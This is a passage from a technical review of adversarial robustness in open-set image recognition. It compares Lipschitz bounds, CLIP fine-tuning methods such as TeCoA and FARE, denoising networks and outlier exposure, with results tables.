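### How can a developer limit the movement?

A training penalty makes $d$ small for the training images under the attacks used in training. Like adversarial training, it gives no guarantee even for those images, and the stability learned on known classes, such as animals, may not carry over to unknown ones, such as trucks.

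A Lipschitz bound avoids that problem. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \le L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for every pair of inputs, whether they show horses, trucks or random noise. Combined with the bound on the score, this means that a rejected image stays rejected under every perturbation shorter than $(t - S(x))/(WL)$, where $t$ is the threshold. With a gap of 0.3, $W = 2$ and $L = 1$, that distance is 0.15. The literature usually states the certificate for labels. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), for example, shows that the certified distance for a label is inversely proportional to $L$.

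A useful $L$ is hard to find. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, notes that every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention is Lipschitz, but that ordinary training leaves the constant unknown. Computing it exactly for a deep network is intractable, according to *LipSSD* (2026). Developers therefore usually bound each layer's constant and multiply the bounds, so a network whose layers all have constants of at most 1 also has a constant of at most 1.

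The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far higher than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the product exceeds a million and the true constant is still 1. Methods that constrain the whole network at once are more accurate but require solving a very large optimisation problem. Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) try to make this practical in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* by splitting the problem into smaller ones, layer by layer.

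Even a constant of 1 can be too large to protect against the usual attacks. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than ten times the distance of 0.15 in the example.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the Lipschitz inequality for a different purpose, to detect altered images. If a small perturbation has changed the predicted class, the new class can have only a small lead over the others. But the classifier may also give its predicted animal only a small lead when the image is an unaltered truck, so a detector that flags small leads could report the truck as an attack.

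### Stability without separation

A feature that is the same for every image has a Lipschitz constant $L$ of 0 but can't separate a horse from a truck. Dividing every feature by ten reduces $L$ to a tenth but makes no decision safer, because the differences between the scores of known and unseen images shrink by the same factor.

If every known image scores more than $Wd$ above every unseen one, an attack on only one of the groups can't reverse any pair, so AUROC stays at 1. If the attack covers both groups, the same guarantee requires a gap of more than $2Wd$. Limiting how far the score can move reduces the gap the system needs, but something else has to create that gap.

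### Two ways to fine-tune CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same feature space. To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and CLIP chooses the text whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. The user can change the list of classes at any time, so researchers can fine-tune the image encoder on ImageNet to make it more robust, then test it on datasets with other classes without further training. They call robustness on those datasets zero-shot robustness.

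"Unseen" is a weaker condition here than in open-set recognition. The classes are absent from the fine-tuning data, but CLIP's pretraining on about 400 million image-text pairs may well have included them. Outsiders can't check because the pretraining data isn't public, as Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. The user also gives the system the name of every new class, and the system always chooses one of those names. Like the transfer-learning experiments, these tests therefore measure whether labels stay correct under attack and don't involve rejection.

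The label-based method is TeCoA, which Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. Let $v_k$ be the text vector for ImageNet class $k$, and let $s_k(x) = \cos(\phi(x), v_k)$. The loss for an image with label $y$ is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x, y) = -\log \frac{e^{s_y(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k(x)/\tau}} ,$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant kept from CLIP's pretraining. TeCoA is ordinary adversarial training of the image encoder on this loss, with frozen text vectors in place of the last layer's weights. Mao and colleagues report that it raised accuracy under attack by more than 31 points, averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

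Schlarmann and colleagues see two weaknesses in TeCoA. Its loss depends only on an image's similarity to a fixed list of ImageNet classes, so training can distort similarities to any other text. The loss also does not depend on the length of the image's feature vector, which is a problem for larger models that take CLIP's features as input and use their length.

Their alternative is FARE. Its loss compares the new encoder $\phi$ with a frozen copy $\phi_0$ of the original:

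$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x) \rVert_2^2 .$$

FARE doesn't use labels or texts, even to generate the attack. A constant feature wouldn't minimise its loss, because the original features differ from image to image. If the loss for an image is $\ell$, the fine-tuned network's features for the altered and unaltered versions both lie within $\sqrt{\ell}$ of the original feature, so they are at most $2\sqrt{\ell}$ apart. When $\ell$ is small, fine-tuning therefore largely preserves whatever separation CLIP's features already had. The same loss would preserve much less separation in a network trained from scratch on six animals, since that network's original features may hardly separate trucks from animals.

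### Accuracy on new datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on ImageNet for two epochs with each method, using ten steps of projected gradient descent. They attacked the resulting models on ImageNet and 13 other datasets with two strong attacks from AutoAttack, a standard test suite. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the brackets show the perturbation size used in training.

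| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 46.1 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 60.6 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 52.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

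Labels help mostly on the dataset that supplied them. When both models are trained and attacked at 2/255, TeCoA leads FARE by 16.2 points on ImageNet but by only 0.5 points on the other datasets, and it trails FARE by seven points on clean images from those other datasets. But FARE does worse than TeCoA when the attack is larger than the one used in training. When both are trained at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255, FARE scores 20.5% and TeCoA scores 27.0%.

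Another of their experiments supports the same point about labels more strongly. They compared a smaller TeCoA model from Mao and colleagues with one they trained themselves using different settings. Under an attack of 1/255, the new model's accuracy was 17.4 points higher on ImageNet, which supplied the fine-tuning classes (53.2% versus 35.8%), but both models averaged 38.2% on the other datasets. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which introduced TeCoA's successor PMG-AFT, had warned that direct adversarial fine-tuning may overfit the fine-tuning data.

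Such a gap can also appear without new classes. Xing and colleagues compared PMG-AFT with their own method, AdvFLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP on web images and their captions. They tested both on ImageNet and on four datasets that share its classes but contain other kinds of image, such as drawings. Under attack, PMG-AFT was eight points more accurate than AdvFLYP on ImageNet (39.4% to 31.2%) but slightly less accurate on the other four datasets, so part of its advantage depended on the style of the images.

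This also affects how to read Schlarmann and colleagues' averages, because two of their 13 "zero-shot" datasets are ImageNet variants of this kind. A third, PCAM, contains tissue images in two classes. FARE trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on it without an attack and 50.2% under both attacks, about what guessing would give. Without these three datasets, TeCoA and FARE trained at 2/255 both average 42.3% under the 2/255 attack. Among the models trained at 4/255, FARE still leads TeCoA under the same attack, 44.3% to 39.9%. The remaining ten datasets aren't wholly new either, as several contain dogs, ships and other things that ImageNet covers.

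Accuracy varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Under the 2/255 attack, FARE trained at that size correctly classifies 90.1% of images in STL-10, a set of everyday objects and animals, but only 5.9% of images in a dataset of aircraft types and 6.2% of satellite images.

The satellite images also show that a penalty measured on training images can fail on other images. FARE is meant to keep the features of unaltered images almost unchanged, and on ImageNet it does, with clean accuracy falling from 74.9% to 74.2%. On satellite images, clean accuracy falls from 62.6% to 25.4%. The label-based method's accuracy there is similar, at 26.1%.

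### Is fine-tuning without labels more robust?

Later comparisons disagree about whether TeCoA or FARE is more robust. Xing and colleagues retrained both, and so did Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. All the results below come from the same small version of CLIP, but the datasets differ, and Cui and colleagues' average includes ImageNet.

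| Comparison | Attack size | TeCoA, clean | FARE, clean | TeCoA, attacked | FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 1/255 | 53.1 | 60.5 | 38.2 | 38.0 |
| Xing and colleagues | 1/255 | 51.4 | 59.5 | 32.2 | 21.0 |
| Cui and colleagues | 2/255 | 49.2 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 29.3 |

FARE's clean accuracy is seven or eight points higher in every comparison. Under attack, the two methods tie in one comparison, and each is more accurate in one of the others.

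FARE may have performed poorly in Xing and colleagues' test because they trained it with two attack steps, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues used ten. When FARE training begins, the new encoder is identical to the original, so the distance that the attack maximises is zero for an unaltered image, and so is its gradient. The attack therefore needs a random starting point and enough steps to find a harmful direction, and two may not be enough. TeCoA's loss has a useful gradient from the start. This explanation is a conjecture, and the two studies also used different learning rates.

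Results for other methods depend even more on the set-up. TGA-ZSR, which trains the encoder to attend to the same parts of an image as the original CLIP, scored 37.9% under ordinary projected gradient descent in Xing and colleagues' test but 0.07% under AutoAttack. Cui and colleagues report 29.3% for it under two of AutoAttack's attacks, with perturbations twice as large. Differences of a few points between methods tested in different papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

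Measurements of the features don't settle the question either. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet validation images at 4/255 and measured how far the resulting features were from the original CLIP's features for the clean images. The mean squared distance was 903.8 for the original CLIP, 335.0 for TeCoA and 81.9 for FARE (the last two both trained at 4/255), and they conclude that FARE's features are the most stable. But the stability of a decision depends on how far an attack moves a feature from the same model's feature for the clean image, and the distances for TeCoA and FARE also include changes from training. Even without an attack, the mean squared distance from the original features was 292.7 for TeCoA and 47.6 for FARE.

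The square roots of these figures give typical distances, which put bounds on that movement. For FARE, the attack moved features by between 2.1 and 16, compared with 30 for the original CLIP, so FARE makes features steadier. For TeCoA, the movement could be between 1.2 and about 35. The measurements show that TeCoA changes CLIP's features more than FARE does, but not that its features are less steady under attack.

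### Which movements matter?

An image's similarity to a text changes only as far as the image's feature moves along the text's vector, whereas the bound $Wd$ treats movement in any direction as equally dangerous. Cui and colleagues use this dependence on direction to compare two kinds of guidance from the original CLIP. Both concern the movement $\Delta$ from the original CLIP's feature of the clean image to the new encoder's feature of the attacked image, with both features scaled to length 1.

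Feature matching penalises $\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$, the same in every direction, much as FARE does. Prediction matching instead keeps the probabilities that CLIP gives to a list of candidate texts close to their original values. For small movements, its penalty is approximately

$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2} \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \big[(v_i - v_j) \cdot \Delta\big]^2 ,$$

where $p_i$ is the original probability of text $i$ and $v_i$ is its vector, also scaled to length 1. The penalty is high for movements that change which of two likely texts fits better, and low for movements that affect only unlikely texts.

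Prediction matching also doesn't penalise a movement that raises an image's similarity to every candidate text by the same amount, because the probabilities don't change and each term in the sum is zero. The label and the maximum softmax probability stay the same, but a score such as the maximum cosine similarity goes up, which could get an image from an unseen class accepted. Feature matching does penalise such a movement. A regulariser that does worse in tests of labels could therefore be better for rejection, depending on the familiarity score.

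Feature-level and prediction-level penalties have different strengths when measured by classification accuracy. When Xing and colleagues added a feature-level penalty to AdvFLYP, clean accuracy on the new datasets rose from 54.3% to 57.5%, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. When they added a prediction-level penalty instead, accuracy under attack rose from 34.9% to 37.4% and clean accuracy fell slightly. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, feature matching gave 58.7% on clean images and 34.4% under attack, and prediction matching gave 54.8% and 34.9%.

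Their own method, TRAG, is designed to combine the two. It makes small changes to the input of the text encoder and records the directions in which the text vectors change most. It then penalises image features more heavily for moving in those directions, including ones that no candidate text represents. TRAG still uses labels because it adds this penalty to a task loss such as TeCoA's. The closest label-free competitor is AGFT, which replaces the correct labels with the original CLIP model's probabilities.

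Cui and colleagues also measured $\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$ under attack on 15 datasets outside the fine-tuning data and counted how many of the original CLIP's correct predictions remained correct.

| Method | Mean $\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$ under attack | Correct predictions kept |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | 0.194 | 39.7% |
| TRAG with plain feature matching | 0.209 | 44.6% |
| TRAG | 0.271 | 46.3% |
| TRAG with prediction matching | 0.346 | 45.5% |
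| TeCoA | 0.476 | 34.5% |
| AGFT | 0.613 | 45.0% |

FARE moves features the least but keeps fewer correct predictions than every method in the table except TeCoA. AGFT moves them about three times as far in squared distance but keeps five percentage points more. FARE's low displacement is encouraging for unseen classes because it holds on average for datasets that FARE never trained on. But the displacement is still much too large to guarantee anything about most images. If 60% of the correct labels change, the features have moved far enough to cross many decision boundaries.

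TRAG's gains in accuracy are small. Under attack, it averages 35.1% over all 16 datasets, compared with 33.6% for AGFT, and its lead shrinks to 1.0 point without ImageNet. On clean images, TRAG's accuracy is 59.6% and AGFT's is 56.4%.

Most other recent successors change the text that guides fine-tuning or the weight of each image. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) replaces class names with detailed captions, so that the attack pushes an image away from its full description. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) also uses richer descriptions, after finding that images altered to fool CLIP when it uses a simple text may not fool it when it uses a fuller one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) gives more weight to images that are hard to protect. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) works on the text encoder instead,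 which is relevant here because the stability bound assumes fixed text vectors and so doesn't cover an attacker who can also change the text.

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) is the work most closely related to rejection. It addresses how attacks tend to reduce CLIP's uncertainty as well as its accuracy. If an attack makes CLIP more confident about an image from an unseen class, that image becomes harder to reject, even if its predicted label doesn't change.

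## Do denoising, reconstruction and self-supervision help with unseen classes?

Denoising, reconstruction and self-supervision help somewhat with unseen classes when the attack targets the predicted label. The Open-Set Defense Network combines all three, and under such attacks its AUROC is about 2 to 9 points higher than adversarial training's, depending on the version and the dataset. Most of the gain seems to come from the denoising layers, and little from reconstruction or self-supervision. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues instead attacked the familiarity score of a CIFAR-10 network, the design kept a small advantage with OpenMax but had none with three other scores.

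### How the 2020 network works

Some regularisers are meant to limit how much a perturbation changes an image's feature. Shao and colleagues instead try to remove the perturbation's effect inside the network and make the feature hold more information about the image.

Their network has four parts. An encoder, which is a ResNet-18 with extra denoising layers, turns an image into a feature of 512 numbers. Three smaller parts then use this feature. A classifier predicts the known class, a decoder redraws the image, and a rotation classifier predicts how far somebody has turned the image. Each training step goes as follows:

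1. Attack the training image $x$ with FGSM or PGD, using its correct label $y$ and the network's current weights. Call the result $x_{\text{adv}}$.
2. Train the encoder and classifier to predict $y$ from $x_{\text{adv}}$.
3. Train the encoder and decoder to rebuild the clean image $x$ from the feature of $x_{\text{adv}}$.
4. Turn the clean image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random, and attack the turned image so that the rotation classifier gets the angle wrong. Train the encoder and rotation classifier to predict the right angle $r$.

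Write $E$ for the encoder, $H$ for the classifier, $G$ for the decoder, $T$ for the rotation classifier and $x^{r}_{\text{adv}}$ for the turned and attacked image. The combined loss is

$$L = \text{CE}\big(H(E(x_{\text{adv}})),\, y\big) + \lVert x - G(E(x_{\text{adv}})) \rVert_2^2 + \text{CE}\big(T(E(x^{r}_{\text{adv}})),\, r\big),$$

with equal weight on the three terms. At test time the system needs only the encoder and the classifier, with OpenMax in place of softmax.

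The denoising layers come after each of the encoder's four main blocks. At that stage, the network represents the image as a grid of positions, each with its own vector $m_i$. The layer replaces each vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the surrounding region:

$$g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\alpha(m_i) \cdot \beta(m_j)/\sqrt{d}}\; m_j}{\sum_j e^{\alpha(m_i) \cdot \beta(m_j)/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small learned transformations and $d$ is the number of channels (the length of each vector). Positions that match position $i$ under these transformations get more weight. This is called non-local averaging because a position can draw on similar parts of the image that aren't next to it.

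Suppose four positions show the same patch of fur and should all have the value 1, but an attack has changed them to 1.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8. If the layer averages them with equal weights, each becomes 1.05, and most of the perturbation is gone. But if the attack raises all four to 1.4, the average is also 1.4, and the layer removes nothing. An attacker who has the network's weights can search for perturbations that averaging doesn't remove, because the layer is differentiable.

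### Why should these parts help with unseen classes?

A denoising layer can help if perturbations look similar in the feature maps of known and unseen classes. The layer averages similar positions in a feature map regardless of the image's class.

The argument for the decoder is that it forces the encoder to keep more detail in the feature. A classifier trained only on class labels needs just enough information to tell the known classes apart. If ears and legs are enough to separate six animals, the feature may leave out wheels, straight edges and metallic colours, and a truck could end up with a feature much like a horse's. The decoder can't reconstruct an image from such a sparse feature. Shao and colleagues point to earlier open-set methods that benefited from more detailed features.

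Rotation prediction is a form of self-supervision, in which the labels come from the data itself. To recognise that a horse is upside down, the encoder has to represent the horse's structure and orientation, which may help separate it from objects with a different structure. The rotated images are also adversarially perturbed, so the task further trains the encoder to remove perturbations.

Neither argument guarantees that unseen classes will be distinguishable from known ones. The decoder and the rotation classifier learn from images of known classes, so if those classes are animals, the added detail may be whatever best describes animals. The extra detail also gives an attacker more to alter.

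The splits in these experiments make the problem harder than separating animals from vehicles. *Supplementary Material for Open-set Adversarial Defense*, by Shao, Perera and colleagues, lists the known CIFAR-10 classes in the first split as airplane, automobile, bird, deer, dog and truck. The network therefore has to recognise a cat as new even though it was trained on dogs.

### What the 2022 version adds

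*Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* replaces the non-local averaging with two attention filters. The first works on channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern. For a feature map $f$, the layer takes the average and the maximum of each channel over all positions, passes both through a small network, and adds the results:

$$A_c(f) = \text{sigmoid}\big(\text{MLP}(\text{AvgPool}(f)) + \text{MLP}(\text{MaxPool}(f))\big).$$

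This gives one number between 0 and 1 per channel, and the layer multiplies each channel by its number. The second filter does the same for positions, using the average and maximum over channels and a convolution. The two filters can weaken the channels and positions that an attack has affected most. They can't restore information that the attack has destroyed, because they only multiply by numbers below 1. The layer calculates both filters from the attacked feature map, so an attacker can influence them.

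The other addition is mutual learning with a peer, an ordinary ResNet-18 that sees only clean images. The main network classifies the attacked version of each image while the peer classifies the clean one, and each also learns to match the other's probabilities. For the main network, the extra term is

$$L_{\text{mut}} = \sum_{k} p^{\text{peer}}_k(x)\, \log \frac{p^{\text{peer}}_k(x)}{p^{\text{main}}_k(x_{\text{adv}})}.$$

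The peer has the same term with the roles exchanged. If the peer gives a clean photograph probabilities of 0.8 for "horse" and 0.15 for "deer", the main network learns to give similar probabilities to the attacked version. The term resembles the one in HAT that keeps a network's clean and attacked predictions close, but here the two predictions come from different networks. The stated aim is to use information from clean images and to guide training to a solution that generalises better to unseen classes.

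The researchers tried a simpler way to use clean images, mixing them with attacked ones in a single network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 39.2% and AUROC was 56.1%, compared with 75.1% and 73.5% for the same design without clean images or a peer. They suggest that one encoder struggles to denoise attacked images and represent clean ones at the same time.

The parts of the 2022 network depend on class labels to different degrees.

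| Loss term | Compares | Class label in the loss | Class label in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | prediction and correct label | yes | yes |
| Reconstruction | rebuilt image and clean image | no | yes |
| Rotation | predicted angle and true angle | no | no |
| Mutual learning | predictions of the two networks | indirectly, through the peer | yes |

The denoising layers have no loss of their own and learn from all four loss terms. Only the rotation task could use a photograph from an unseen class, such as a truck, exactly as it uses one from a known class, such as a horse. The reconstruction task could also use truck photographs if a developer generated the attack without a correct label, but all the training images in these experiments show known classes.

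### Gains under attacks on the label

The table gives AUROC in per cent under PGD, with the spread across three splits. All the systems use OpenMax, and the attack alters images from both known and unseen classes.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | 2020 network | 2022, without the peer | 2022, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.8 ± 3.2 | 70.7 ± 1.8 | 73.5 ± 2.7 | 74.4 ± 2.1 |
| SVHN | 65.3 ± 4.1 | 71.6 ± 2.7 | 73.1 ± 4.8 | 74.5 ± 2.8 |
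| TinyImageNet | 56.6 ± 1.0 | 58.3 ± 1.9 | 58.5 ± 0.3 | 59.9 ± 0.8 |

The 2020 network beats adversarial training by more than the spread only on SVHN, while the full 2022 network does so on all three datasets. On ImageNet, with a single split, the full 2022 network's AUROC is 57.0%, compared with 54.1% for adversarial training. The systems also rank in the same order in every row, which would be unlikely if the differences were only noise.

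The full 2022 network recovers 81% of the AUROC that an undefended network loses to the attack on CIFAR-10, and 55% on SVHN. Adversarial training recovers 65% and 30%. Accuracy on known classes also improves, by 3 to 5 points. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the gain in AUROC is larger than the gain in accuracy, so the additions seem to help with unseen classes in particular. On ImageNet, the gain in AUROC is smaller than the gain in accuracy.

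The gains are largest when the unseen images come from other datasets. When all ten CIFAR-10 classes are known and the unseen images come from ImageNet or LSUN, the full 2022 network has a macro-averaged F1 score of 58% to 67% under PGD, compared with about 35% for adversarial training.

Results under the one-step FGSM attack look even better but are less reliable. The 88.2% accuracy and 79.1% AUROC given in the introduction to the 2020 paper are both FGSM figures. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 network is 93.4% accurate when FGSM uses its own weights, but 83.0% accurate when the attack comes from a different network. This reverses the usual order, as also happens with adversarial training, and label leaking is a likely cause in both cases.

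### Which parts produce the gain?

The 2022 paper includes an ablation on CIFAR-10, in which the researchers trained versions of the network with some parts missing and attacked them with PGD. AUROC was 66.1% for the encoder and classifier alone and 73.7% for the full model. Most parts appear in several combinations, so readers can check whether a part's effect depends on which other parts are present.

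| Part added | Comparisons | Change in AUROC | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 4 | +3.2 to +4.7 | +0.1 to +2.1 |
| Mutual learning | 2 | +2.0 to +2.8 | +0.1 to +1.0 |
| Decoder | 3 | +0.7 to +1.7 | −1.1 to +1.0 |
| Rotation prediction | 3 | −0.3 to +1.2 | +2.2 to +3.3 |

The attention layers help most with unseen classes. Adding both the decoder and rotation prediction raises AUROC by only 0.9 points without these layers and by 1.8 points with them. Rotation prediction was meant to make unseen classes easier to detect by producing richer features, but it mainly improves accuracy on known classes.

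The smaller effects may not be real. The ablation gives no spread, and its figures for the undefended network differ from the averages over three splits, so it probably covers one split. The 2020 paper has its own ablation, and one combination (encoder, decoder and rotation prediction) appears in both, with an AUROC of 68.5% in the first ablation and 67.0% in the 2020 one. That 1.5-point difference is about as large as the decoder's largest gain and larger than any effect of rotation prediction. In the 2020 ablation, adding the decoder to an encoder with denoising layers also lowered AUROC from 68.5% to 68.2%.

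The attention layers' gain of more than three points is harder to dismiss. But it doesn't prove that the layers work by removing noise, because they also add weights and change what the network can represent. The researchers show feature maps in which the 2022 network suppresses scattered activity while preserving the object. These maps fit the denoising explanation, but the researchers chose them at random from a single block and didn't measure the effect over a whole dataset.

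The ablation covers only CIFAR-10, so it doesn't explain the larger gains on SVHN either. Rotation seems a poor task for house numbers, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

### The retest with a rejection attack

Azizmalayeri and colleagues retested the network with all ten CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes and images from other datasets as the unseen ones. They describe a version with attention layers, a decoder and self-supervision, but don't mention mutual learning. Without an attack, its AUROC with OpenMax was 82.7%. The label attack lowered this to 81.3%, while a rejection attack on known images lowered it to 54.4%.

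When the rejection attack altered only unseen images, AUROC was 55.4%. The table gives the AUROC for four familiarity scores when the attack altered both seen and unseen images. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature lies from the nearest class mean, adjusted for how much features vary in each direction. The relative version subtracts the feature's distance to the mean of all the training images.

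| Score | Adversarial training, no attack | Open-Set Defense Network, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked | Open-Set Defense Network, attacked | HAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 73.5 | 69.8 | 17.4 | 15.4 | 32.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.1 | 62.6 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 36.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83.6 | 77.6 | 15.1 | 12.3 | 25.8 |
| OpenMax | 80.5 | 82.7 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 41.5 |

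With OpenMax, the network does slightly better than adversarial training, both with and without an attack. With the other three scores, its AUROC is lower on unaltered images and lower or about equal under attack. This counts against the claim that a decoder and self-supervision make features more informative about unseen classes. If they did, scores that measure distances between those features should also have improved.

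The results on CIFAR-100 don't support the claim either. With OpenMax, the network does no better than adversarial training (12.3% compared with 13.2%). With Mahalanobis distance, its average AUROC is 21.6%, twice that of adversarial training, but most of that advantage comes from one dataset of handwritten digits, on which it reaches 82.0%. Its average without that dataset is 13.0%.

### What survives the retest?

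The retest shows that the network does not make rejection robust. When both known and unseen images are attacked, an altered unseen image gets a higher OpenMax score than an altered known one in about three-quarters of pairs. The retest also shows that a good AUROC under label attacks is weak evidence of robustness to rejection attacks.

The retest limited perturbations to 8/255, which was below the original limit, but they did more damage because they had a different target. Even with a limit of 4/255, the network's AUROC with OpenMax was only 53.5% when both groups were attacked.

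The source of the unseen images is a more serious difference, because the original AUROC results used held-out classes. But the F1 test in the 2022 paper, like the retest, treated all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and included LSUN scenes among the unseen images. In that test, the 2022 network without the peer beat adversarial training by 18 to 26 points across the four sets of unseen images. In the retest on LSUN, with a rejection attack on both known and unseen images, the network's AUROC was 20.7%, against 19.6% for adversarial training. F1 and AUROC aren't directly comparable, since F1 also rewards correct labels, but the network's advantage nearly disappeared on similar data.

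Mirzaei and colleagues found that adversarial training had a low AUROC under rejection attacks with either source of unseen images. The retest has no held-out classes, but it includes unseen images from CIFAR-100, which resemble CIFAR-10 photographs in style. With both groups under attack, the AUROC on these images is 18.1% for the Open-Set Defense Network, 16.0% for adversarial training and 36.8% for HAT.

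The original comparison still holds when an attacker only wants to change which known class the system predicts. Under these attacks, the 2022 network is more accurate than adversarial training and also ranks images from unseen classes better. On CIFAR-10 with OpenMax, it keeps a lead of 4 to 8 points even under rejection attacks.

HAT leads by more, although it has no decoder, rotation task or denoising layers and differs from adversarial training only in how it penalises errors. A developer could train the attention layers with HAT's loss, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't test this combination.

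### UNICAD: denoise only what looks unfamiliar

Lopez Pellicer, Giatgong and colleagues (2024), in *UNICAD*, use a denoiser to decide why an image looks unfamiliar. The system stores prototypes, which are the features of a few representative training images from each class, about 0.17% of the training set. It then treats a new image as follows:

1. Compute the image's feature and its similarity to the nearest prototype.
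2. If the similarity is not unusually low, assign that prototype's class. "Unusually low" means more than $m$ standard deviations below a running average.
3. Otherwise, pass the image through a denoising autoencoder and measure the similarity again.
4. If the similarity is now normal, assign the class and flag the original image as attacked. If it is still low, treat the image as a new class and store a new prototype for it.

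This gives the system a way to tell an attacked horse from a clean truck, where a single threshold would reject both. It works only if the denoiser restores the horse without redrawing the truck as a known class. The denoiser's loss therefore compares the rebuilt image with the clean one on pixel values, visual structure and the cosine similarity of their features. The loss uses no class labels, but the training images come from known classes, and the attacked ones were made with FGSM.

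Lopez Pellicer and colleagues tested new-class detection by training on nine CIFAR-10 classes and leaving out trucks. With no attack on the trucks, the system detected 62.3% of them using features from VGG-16, a standard network that they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and 83.4% using features from DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabelled images.

The denoiser did not contribute to these detection rates. xClass, an older system without a denoiser, also detected 62.3% of trucks with VGG-16 features. The improvement to 83.4% came from switching to DINOv2 features. This is some evidence that large-scale self-supervision helps, although DINOv2 also differs from VGG-16 in design, and its training images probably included trucks.

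The detection rate is also an incomplete measure because the test images were all trucks, so a system that called every image new would have scored 100%. UNICAD was less extreme in a separate experiment with all ten classes known. Its DINOv2 version correctly labelled 92.9% of unaltered images at the first check, so it can't have flagged more than about 7% of them as new.

On attacked images of known classes, the system's accuracy with DINOv2 features was 76% to 82%. The denoiser with an ordinary classifier, which could not declare a new class, reached 89% to 94%. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the system's ability to detect new classes and its use of prototypes. Some attacked images of known classes probably still look unfamiliar after denoising, so the system would wrongly label them as new.

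They don't report a rejection attack, and the design is clearly vulnerable to one. Suppose the threshold is a similarity of 0.6 and a truck scores 0.4. The system sends it to the denoiser, finds that it still scores 0.4, and correctly declares a new class. If an attacker first raises the truck's similarity to an automobile prototype to 0.7, the system labels it "automobile" at step 2 and never runs the denoiser, so even a better denoiser would not prevent the error.

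An attack that makes a known class look new could have lasting effects. If a perturbed image of a horse still looks unfamiliar after denoising, the system stores a prototype for a class that doesn't exist, and later images may match it.

### Denoisers from 2025

Newer denoisers are tested against stronger attacks, but still on known classes. *FlowPure* (2025) introduces a purifier, a network that cleans an image before classification, and tests it against attackers who know about the purifier and can compute gradients through it. The paper also uses the purifier to detect attacks. The purifier learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which to move an image to clean it, and a high initial velocity suggests that the image lies outside the normal data. The preliminary detection test compares attacked images with clean ones. Like other detectors of adversarial inputs, this one might report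 an unaltered image of a truck as an attack if the purifier was trained only on animals.

*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) comes closer to the open-set problem by asking that a purifier $P$ preserve the classifier's answer on unseen images $x'$:

$$c(P(x')) = c(x').$$

This condition doesn't need a correct label, so it can apply to a truck. But $c$ is the predicted label, so a purifier could keep the truck's label at "horse" while raising its familiarity score enough for the system to accept it. To preserve the decision to accept or reject, $S(P(x'))$ and $S(x')$ must fall on the same side of the threshold. A robust defence must also keep $S(P(x'+\delta))$ on that side for every permitted perturbation $\delta$.

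## Does training on examples of the unknown close the gap?

Training on examples of the unknown closes much of the gap when unseen images come from other datasets, but much less when they resemble the known classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and an attacker altering both known and unseen images, a method called ATD scores an AUROC of 69.3%, averaged over eight other datasets. HAT, the best defence in the same test that learns only from known classes, scores 41.5%. When the unseen images come from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10, ATD scores 38.0% and HAT 36.8%. A later method, RODEO, does far better on classes held out from the same dataset as the known ones, but its training images may include artificial pictures of those held-out classes.

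A developer can't know which unknown classes a model will encounter, but can collect photographs that show none of the known ones. Researchers call these images outliers, and they call training on them outlier exposure. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, outlier exposure includes a term in the training objective for images that have no correct label.

### ALOE: attack the outliers too

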